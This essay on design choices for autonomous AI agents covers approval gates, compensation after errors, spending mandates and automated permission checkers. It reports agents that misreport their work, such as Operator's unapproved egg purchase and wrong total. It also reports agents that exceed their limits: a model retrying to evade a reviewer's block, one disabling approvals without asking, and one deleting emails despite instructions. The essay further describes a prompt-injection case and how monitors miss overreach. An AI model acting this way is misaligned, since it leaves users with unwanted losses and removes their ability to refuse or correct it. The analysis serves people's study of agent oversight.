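# Asking Permission First or Paying Afterwards: Two Designs for Autonomous AI Agents

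## The two designs and where the distinction comes from

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that can act as well as produce text. It can pay for goods, delete files or send messages on behalf of a person or firm, called its user. The company that builds or operates the agent is its provider. Because the agent's actions can cost money or do damage, the provider must decide when it may act. The provider can build the agent to get consent before acting, or let it act and arrange for someone to reverse the action or pay for the harm if something goes wrong.

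*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. The essay ranks agents on five levels by the user's role. At the fourth level the user is an approver who signs off on consequential actions, and at the fifth the user is an observer who can only watch the agent or switch it off. The scale covers what the user does while the agent works but not what happens to a loss afterwards, which is the other half of the problem.

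### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) had presented the agent as a research preview some weeks earlier. Operator used its own web browser, typing, clicking and scrolling as a person would.

In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Fowler describes what followed. Fowler logged Operator in to some grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, but that site had a $20 minimum order, and Operator moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later a phone alert showed a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and fees for priority, delivery, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43.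 Operator reported the purchase only after making it, and incorrectly gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI had a rule against this. Its launch announcement, as quoted by Futurism, said Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that stricter confirmation requirements were coming. Operator was therefore designed to ask first but failed to do so. Fowler's column mentions no refund, so the second design, paying afterwards, apparently didn't remedy the error either.

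If the first design had worked, the agent would have stopped at checkout. *Enable agents to spend*, a developer guide from the payments company Stripe, describes one way to build this. The agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves the request, and Stripe's wallet, Link, returns a single-use payment credential for that purchase. Fowler, who had asked only for a search, would presumably have refused. But customers can consent only to what they see, so if the request had shown Operator's mistaken total, Fowler would have seen $19.68, and protection would have depended on the wallet declining the larger charge.

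Under the second design, Operator buys the eggs, Fowler complains, and somebody compensates Fowler. American Express announced a promise of this kind in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still states the terms in the future tense. If a cardholder authorizes a registered agent to make a purchase, and the agent passes on the customer's authenticated intent, the company will protect eligible customers from charges caused by the agent's error. Fowler, who authorized no purchase at all, might not qualify under those terms. Fowler also received a dozen eggs, which were worth something, so somebody other than Fowler would have to decide whether the right refund is $31.43 or less.

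### Three rules from the law of property

For half a century, lawyers have told the two arrangements apart by who sets the price. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start from what they call an entitlement, a claim that the state will back, such as the right to keep one's land or to have quiet. The state must first decide who holds the entitlement, and then how to protect it. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways of protecting it.

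Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Someone who wants a neighbour's bicycle has to meet the neighbour's price or go without. Under a liability rule, a person may take or destroy the thing without asking, provided they pay a value that a public body sets. A driver who dents a parked car owes the cost of repair, even if the owner would never have agreed to the dent for that sum. Under a rule of inalienability, the holder may not sell the thing at all, as with a kidney.

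The same object can fall under all three. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a private buyer needs the owner's agreement to buy his house, the government can take it for a public purpose if it pays compensation, and a sale is invalid if the owner was drunk when he made it.

Property rules look like the natural default, so liability rules need a justification. The paper's main one is that bargaining is sometimes too costly. In its example, 1,000 people own equal parcels of a tract of land, and each values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay $100 to have a park there, or $10 million in all. A sale could benefit everyone, but it may never happen. Owners who guess at the $2 million surplus have reason to hold out for a share of it, and the deal collapses if enough of them demand more than $10,000. Citizens may also understate what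 the park is worth to them and hope that others will make up the money. A public valuation imposed on everyone avoids both obstacles. The problem is clearer with accidents, since a driver cannot negotiate beforehand with everyone the car might hit.

This shortcut disadvantages people whose valuation is unusual. An owner who says a parcel is worth $12,000 may be bluffing or may be attached to the place, and an official who sees identical plots selling for $10,000 cannot tell which. Calabresi and Melamed accept that compensation will therefore often be too high or too low, and they defend it only where the market would do worse.

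### What carries over to agents

An approval gate stops the agent until someone allows the specific action, which protects the user's money or files with a property rule. An agent that acts first and leaves somebody to pay works under a liability rule. The third rule roughly corresponds to actions that the agent will not take even when the user asks, though the user can still do them by hand. Operator was supposed to decline certain sensitive tasks, such as filling out a job application, and OpenAI trained its successor, the agent mode in ChatGPT, to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP.

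The argument from costly bargaining applies less neatly to Operator. It had to ask one question of one user, Fowler, who was already logged in, rather than bargain with a thousand owners who might hold out for a better price. Asking does take attention and time, and Fowler counted Operator's constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. But the burden is small for a single grocery order, so Calabresi and Melamed's reason for dropping consent hardly applies. It applies better to a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon, each of which could in principle need separate approval. It applies best when an agent affects people it cannot find in advance, like the pedestrians in the accident example.

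A second difference is who sets the damages. In the legal model, a court or another public body does. When an agent errs, the first figure is likely to come from a company's terms of service or its refund desk, and that company may be the one that has to pay.

### Whose consent, and who is paid

Even a grocery order involves more than two parties, and consent and payment point to different ones.

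| Party | In the egg purchase | Whose consent? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Fowler | Consents to the purchase, the total and the use of the card | Has a claim when the agent buys something unwanted |
| Provider | OpenAI | Consents to its agent doing this kind of task | Seldom has a claim; more often faces one |
| Merchant | Instacart and the grocer | Consents to selling to an agent | Has a claim when a reversed payment leaves it out of pocket |
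| Bank | The issuer of Fowler's card | Consents to releasing the money | Has a claim when it has refunded the user for another party's mistake |
| Outsider | A friend, say, if Operator had given out the friend's address | Has agreed to nothing | Has a claim that no contract provides for |

Permission from one party does not bind another. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online shops accept agents and others, including Amazon, block them. Fowler's approval would not have obliged a shop that blocks agents to accept one.

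A customer's consent can also settle who pays for an agent's mistakes before any occur. In March 2026, the American retailer Target changed its terms so that purchases by an authorized agent count as "transactions authorized by you", as quoted by TechSpot. A customer who authorizes an agent therefore bears the loss from its mistakes. Other companies have assigned liability differently. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported on a June panel at which Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a financial data company, described liability as "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company". Another speaker, the restaurant entrepreneur Ben Leventhal, expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud in the meantime, as they do in most online card payments.

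### Undoing and compensation

"Making good" can mean undoing a loss or compensating for it, and a refund tends to blur the difference. Undoing restores the earlier state, wholly or in part, so the loss shrinks. Compensation is money paid to whoever suffered the loss, which moves the loss to the payer without removing it. If Fowler had cancelled before anyone packed the eggs, the purchase would have been almost completely undone, but once a courier had driven them across town, no refund could give back the courier's time.

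Suppose the store had taken the eggs back and refunded the $13.19, but the fees and the tip stayed paid. Fowler would still have lost $18.24. This is the residual loss, the harm that remains after everything that can be undone has been. If OpenAI then paid that sum, Fowler would be fully compensated and OpenAI would bear the loss. The $13.19 refund undoes that part of the purchase only if the store can resell the eggs. If the store has to throw them away, it has compensated Fowler at its own expense. The same refund appears on the card statement in both cases, but in the second the eggs are wasted.

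Companies can offer to undo an agent's action without offering compensation, or the reverse. Target's terms promise no compensation for an agent's errors, but a spokesperson confirmed that customers may still try to return what the agent bought, as Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reported. American Express proposes to protect customers from the charge, regardless of what happens to the goods. If a coding agent deletes a folder, restoring a backup undoes the deletion, while a payment compensates the user for it. A user who needs the folder by morning will not think the two are equivalent.

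### Mixed products, and how much agents buy in late 2026

Few products use only one of the two designs. Link lets users approve the amount of each purchase, or approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent. A user might allow purchases under $20 without approval and require it above that, in which case the agent would have had to ask before buying the eggs at their true price. The plan that Visa and OpenAI announced in June adds the second design, giving users recourse after any purchase, including those they didn't approve individually. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps and approval requirements, while Visa would handle refunds and chargebacks, the reversals of disputed card payments.

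In practice, asking permission first is still the dominant design. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a wallet that requires a security check for every purchase and keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Users review the items and total, choose a card and approve with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Meta's personal agent, Muse, pays through Link, and Stripe has it ask the customer to approve the total each time. OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

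Agents still rarely buy things unaided. Autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by agents over those days, according to a New York Times figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe's payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier totaled $40 billion, two thousand times as much. If the $20 million includes Muse orders that customers approved one by one, it overstates what agents bought unaided.

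Shoppers have some reason to hold back. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 23% of American adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. In many of the failures, the agent bought the wrong thing because it misread the shopper's preferences or did not ask the right questions. At that rate, a company that promised to refund every wrong purchase would often have to pay.

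## Asking before each action: how approval works and what it catches

An approval gate can fail because the agent doesn't stop to ask when it should, as happened with Fowler's eggs, or because it asks and the person approves something harmful. Researchers have measured both failures, and in 2026 the person's approval looks like the weaker part.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent decides to delete some old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The model can only write a request that names an operation and its details, and the software around the model carries it out. The approval gate is part of that software, which can hold a request back before acting on it.

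Rules sort each request before it reaches a person. In the typical order given by *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules block certain actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and anything left over goes to a person. Designers base these rules on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it might do. Users can set some of the rules too. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), users of Claude, the company's AI model, can let it read their calendar freely but have it ask before sending an invitation. Running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can work without touching anything else, removes many more approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its coding agent, Claude Code.

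The remaining requests reach the person as prompts. If the person allows the action, the software runs it and returns the result to the agent. If the person refuses, the agent receives a notice and has to find another way or stop. Refusals can be ambiguous, since a programmer who won't let the agent delete a branch may object to that one command or to deleting branches at all. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they recommend that tools let users say which they mean. Agents also don't always accept a refusal. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

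### Stopping at checkout

For a shopping agent, the most important approval request comes just before payment. OpenAI relies partly on the model itself to recognise that moment, and trained ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, including every case involving a financial transaction. A year later, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models asked before 98% to 100% of financial transactions and about 93% of actions in a general category.

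Results are worse on harder tests. For the Astra system card, OpenAI put models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, though every task had a safe solution. Left to its own judgment, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0%. With a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to pause for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI designed these tasks to trip models up, so we can infer little from the rates about ordinary shopping. But the policy removed four-fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions and only about a third of Astra's. Presumably many of the remaining errors occur because the model doesn't notice that there is anything to ask about.

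An instruction to ask first also does not physically prevent the agent from acting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Enforcing approval outside the model is safer. In the set-up described earlier, Link withholds the payment credential until the customer approves, so a model that doesn't ask can't pay. Fowler lacked that protection because Operator could use the saved cards. Even an external check can fail if the agent can change its settings. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests. Astra turned off approval for the helper's individual actions, without asking, and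 then scheduled it to run.

### What people catch

Once the agent has stopped to ask, protection depends on the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that measured this rate. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

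Only 143 of the testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated checker, an AI model that Anthropic built to approve or block actions in the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught just six that the checker allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

The testers' results only partly support the usual explanation, approval fatigue, which is the habit of approving without reading after too many prompts. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed five in six even early on, so fatigue within the session cannot be the main cause. The decline may also be partly due to differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous prompt and those who had reached 50 prompts by then may have been the hastier ones.

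The experiment has other limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, and a careless click had no consequences for them. A developer who could lose their own database might read more closely. Anthropic makes the checker and published the result in the announcement that made the checker the default. Finally, the commands were obviously dangerous, and an automated reviewer handles those better than cases that depend on what the user wanted but didn't say.

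Independent studies have found higher but still poor catch rates. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. About a third let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and 30 of 34 let it phone the airport. For another group, an AI reviewer handled the routine actions and referred only ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so seeing fewer prompts did not help people catch more of them.

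These participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because bad requests were so frequent. Someone who has just refused an unwanted purchase has a reason to keep checking requests. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary coding, so Anthropic's test, with its single swapped prompt, is more realistic in that respect.

### What the prompt shows

Approval sometimes fails because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

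Even a complete description of one action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can spot the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

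Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
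| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of approving | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra gain from organizing that information around consequences could be due to chance. Better prompts take about twice as long to read, and at 33 seconds each, a hundred of them would take most of an hour. Detailed prompts therefore make sense for a few important decisions but not for every command.

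### Single steps and whole plans

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to approve individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts, and the user can edit it.

The two rates measure different things. Most single commands are harmless, so a low refusal rate is partly to be expected. Someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, so the 39% rate doesn't show that people catch 39% of dangerous plans. Still, the gap suggests that users engage with questions they have an opinion about. A programmer who can't tell whether a command is safe may still know that the old branches should stay. Similarly, asking shoppers what they want would address the misread preferences in Visa's trials more directly than asking them to approve the total.

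Some later actions still need a check after the user approves the plan. The user in the invoice example could have approved a sensible plan and still lost the data, because the hidden instructions took effect only after work had begun. It is reasonable for the agent to ask for approval of the plan at the start, and again before any consequential action that the plan did not mention.

### Supervision in practice

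Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In a February 2026 study of how people use its agents, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by around 750 sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Over the same range, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that they had switched from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study's caution that part of the rise in automatic approval may just come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code then required manual approval by default.

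*SWE-chat* (2026) found a similar pattern in independent data from real coding sessions. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. They were paying attention, but they did much of their supervising after the agent had acted. That works for code, which they can revise, but not for an email that has already been sent.

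Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible in its study, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). If software could identify those actions reliably, an agent that needed approval only for them would stop to ask once every 125 actions on average.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found supervision more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. One respondent wanted to set limits on the agent "without having to supervise every action".

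### The automated checker

Companies have responded by giving the reviewer's job to another AI model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of research proposals and commercial products, notes that this is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over that model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage checker that reviews most of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit code within the project without review, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. For other actions, the first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning.

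The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the material the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to approve an action, and it left out the material because attackers can plant instructions in it. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a numbered job that the user never mentioned, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

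In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for the full system. The checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed about nine of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, or 17%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms.

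A false alarm does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Those figures show that the reviewer seldom interrupts people, but they don't measure how much harm it lets through.

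For ordinary use, Anthropic's best evidence comes from sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

In August Anthropic began making the checker the default on its paid individual and team plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is now the starting mode on every plan. Cursor makes its own checker the default for new users. Unlike the payment wallets, two major coding tools now have software review actions by default.

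### Consent or a prediction of consent

Anthropic found that in most of the checker's misses, the checker had correctly identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might write "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of changes put forward for others to review. The agent then proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier versions, and the checker treats the loose instruction as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

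A more capable checker may not solve this, because the information it needs is often missing. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Claude Code's checker did best, approving 13 of 24. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated experiment files but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

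Replacing the checkers with stronger models brought no reliable improvement, but stating the limits in the request reduced the share of unauthorized actions approved to between 8% and 26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 runs. Claude Code's checker catches 89% of obviously dangerous commands, but fewer than half of those that are wrong only because of something the user didn't say.

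A checker predicts the user's consent instead of obtaining it. Under a property rule, the owner can refuse for reasons that nobody else knows. A checker is closer to Calabresi and Melamed's official, who cannot tell whether an owner's attachment to a plot is real. It can estimate what a typical user would accept, but only the actual user knows, for example, that the files belong to a colleague. Past approvals are also a poor guide. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a checker that approved everything would match their decisions 97% of the time and stop nothing. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as lasting preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

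The best counterargument is that the user consented to the checker itself, much as an employer authorizes an assistant to sign for deliveries. This has some force if the user understood and chose the setting, but less if it was the default. Direct approval can also fail to secure real consent, as when a tester approved a dangerous command without reading it. The evidence suggests that the checker catches obvious dangers better than a typical user does. But when the checker is wrong, the user has lost the chance to refuse and gained no claim to compensation. Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the checker mentions this.

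Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also designed the checker never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to send them must switch the checker off or run the command by hand.

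## Permission given in advance: mandates and spending limits

A user can give an agent a standing mandate, which approves a whole class of actions in advance and states the limits, as in "buy these shoes if they fall below $100 this month". The user then doesn't have to approve each action or leave the decision to an automated checker. A standing mandate is still a property rule, but the user sets the price before knowing which purchase will result.

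A mandate can bind an agent only if someone other than the agent can check it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a shared format for mandates that agents, shops and payment companies can all read. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to an industry association that develops open standards.

### Buying the shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses almost the same example, a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent first repeats back its interpretation of the request, then drafts two documents. The checkout mandate specifies which product codes are acceptable, how many items to buy, and from which shops. The payment mandate specifies the range for the final charge, who may receive it, which cards the agent may use, and the earliest and latest payment dates. Both mandates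 are "open" at this stage because they don't yet refer to a particular purchase.

The user reads the mandates on a screen run by ordinary software, since AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to control this step. The user then approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and can leave. The approval produces a digital signature, a code that identifies the signer and reveals any later change to the text. The mandates also specify the agent's digital key, so a thief who copied them could not use them with another agent.

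AP2 allows either the user or the agent's provider to sign. A user signs with a digital credential from a bank or another trusted issuer. If the provider signs instead, it runs the approval screen and uses its own key. Its signature is then only its claim that the user agreed, and the provider may be the company the user later blames.

Suppose a shop cuts the price to $94 two weeks later. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed checkout listing the item and the total. The agent adds a "closed" version of each mandate, which ties the user's permission to this checkout and states the shop, the card and the exact amount. It signs both with its own key.

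Several companies then check the documents:

- The wallet, which holds the user's card details, compares the payment with the user's limits. If they match, it issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may make the same comparison.
- The shop confirms that the product, the quantity and the shop itself are on the user's list, and that the cart hasn't changed.
- The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
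- The user's bank approves or declines the charge, as with any card payment.

AP2 requires companies to run its checks in ordinary code, even if they use an AI model for other work. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions that an agent will follow, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An agent that misreads the request or follows a planted instruction still can't spend $140 on the shoes, because the wallet will reject the payment.

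The spending limit applies to the total charge, including shipping. A purchase of $94 shoes with $8 shipping would fail, even though the user might have been happy to pay the $102.

If the user is present at checkout, the agent assembles the cart first, then the user sees the finished purchase and signs the closed mandates directly. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, notes that an ordinary online checkout can often serve this purpose. If the user is absent and the shop can't tell whether a cart meets the user's limits, the shop returns an error, and the agent has to bring the user back to approve the purchase.

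### Which limits software can enforce

Each limit that AP2 can enforce compares a number, a date or a code in the mandate with one in the transaction.

| What the user wants | How AP2 expresses it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| "Under $100" | A range for the final charge | Wallet |
| "From one of these two shops" | A list of permitted sellers | Shop and wallet |
| "This month" | Earliest and latest payment dates | Wallet |
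| "These shoes, in red or blue" | A list of product codes and a quantity | Shop |
| "Once a month, at most 12 times" | A frequency and a maximum number of uses | Wallet |
| "Something nice" | No equivalent | Nobody |

Many requests contain both kinds of limit. In another of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but "close to the main stage" is a judgement unless someone converts it into data, such as a list of acceptable seating blocks. AP2 lets companies define new limits, but a company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. A new limit is therefore useful only where the shop or wallet supports it.

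Even some factual requests fall outside the current list of limits. The date limit applies to the day of payment, so it can't enforce "deliver by Friday". AP2's sample checkout includes the shop's return policy, but none of the standard limits checks it.

The same distinction applies to coding work. A user can restrict an agent to one folder or one branch, and ordinary code can check each file path against the list, but that check cannot determine whether the agent has tidied the project well.

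### Why a cap on each purchase is not enough

A user who lets an agent restock household supplies might set a limit of $50 per purchase. The agent could still spend $2,000 on forty $50 purchases without exceeding the limit. This could happen simply because the agent doesn't recognise its earlier orders and keeps repeating them.

The most an agent can spend under a mandate is the smaller of *n × p* and *B*, where *p* is the cap on each purchase, *n* is the maximum number of purchases, and *B* is the cumulative cap. If the user sets only *p*, the total has no fixed limit. AP2 provides for all three limits. With a cumulative cap of $300, six purchases of $50 would go through and the wallet would refuse the seventh.

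A cumulative cap is harder to enforce because somebody must keep a running total. A single wallet can do this if every payment passes through it. But an AP2 mandate may list several payment methods, possibly managed by different companies, and the specification doesn't explain how they would share the total. If two companies each tracked only their own payments, they could together allow $600 of spending on a $300 budget. The budget also applies to only one mandate, so a user who signs five mandates at $300 each has authorized $1,500. A cap on the whole account would cover both cases.

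Buying just one pair of shoes raises the same difficulty. AP2 forbids the agent to sign for a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection of the first. Wallets, networks and payment processors may refuse duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. It advises providers to enforce the rule with ordinary code that the AI model can't influence. That is sensible, but it means protection against a second purchase depends largely on the agent's own provider, even though the protocol is otherwise designed not to rely on trust in the agent.

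### Valid signatures, wrong shoes

A purchase can pass every check and still be wrong. AP2's sample mandate lists a sneaker with the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size, a women's 9, appears only in the product code. Suppose the user wears a men's 9, but the agent picks this code when it drafts the mandate. The approval screen shows the title in large type and the code in small. The user sees the right shoe, ceiling and month, and approves.

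The price then falls to $94 because the shop is clearing its stock and accepts no returns. The agent buys the shoes, and they arrive about a size and a half too small. The signatures of the user, the shop and the agent are all genuine. The product code is on the list, the charge is under $100, and the payment falls within the month.

AP2 is meant to prevent "hallucinated" purchases by requiring signed proof of what the user intended, so that nobody has to rely on a model's interpretation. This works if the agent goes wrong after the user has signed. If the agent had tried to buy a different sneaker, the shop would have refused. Here the agent made its mistake while drafting what the user would sign, so the signed instruction contained the mistake. A clearer screen would make the error easier to catch, but the user would still have to notice it.

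A mandate can also remain active after the user no longer wants the purchase. The user might find the shoes elsewhere on the 10th, buy them and forget to cancel the mandate, and the agent would buy a second pair on the 14th with full authority. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and its sample mandate lasts one hour. An hour is too short for someone waiting for a price cut, so the mandates that save the user the most effort also leave the most time for a change of mind. AP2 suggests that agents show users their active mandates and notify them of activity, but this helps only if the user looks before the agent buys.

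### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard announced its own format, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. It developed the format with Google, according to PPC Land (2026). The two designs are closely related. A summary by the Legal Context Protocol describes three layers: a credential linking the user to a card, the user's signed limits, and the agent's signed action. The third layer appears only when the agent acts alone. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, if the user is present, the second layer contains the final purchase instead of limits.

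AP2 recommends a short life for each mandate but sets no maximum, whereas a Verifiable Intent authorization lasts about 15 minutes if the user is present and between 24 hours and 30 days if not. The 30-day maximum would just about cover the month-long wait for cheaper shoes. Verifiable Intent can also restrict purchases to a type of merchant or a geographic area, which AP2's standard limits don't cover. PYMNTS reported in April that the FIDO Alliance is drawing on both formats for a common specification, so they may eventually merge.

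American Express published its Intent Intelligence Framework on 13 October 2026. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) describes how it works in *美國運通公開AI購物授權框架，代買前先確認條件*. The agent organises the user's instructions into conditions, such as a maximum amount, preferred merchants and an expiry date. The cardholder proves their identity and confirms those conditions. The system then creates an identifier for the intent and a "Proof of Intent Token" that carries the main limits. The agent exchanges this token for a restricted payment credential, which it uses at checkout instead of the card number. A token can cover one or more transactions at one or more merchants.

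The card issuer can therefore see what the customer agreed to before it decides whether to approve the charge. American Express lists three errors an agent might make: misunderstanding the instructions, changing the cart after the customer has confirmed, or filling in the wrong items. The framework most directly addresses changes made after confirmation. It may not catch a misunderstanding if the customer confirms it, as in the case of the shoes. Developers were still connecting their agents to the system when 林 reported on it.

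For most card payments, the issuer still lacks details of what the consumer authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange these details. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a shared way to provide them.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

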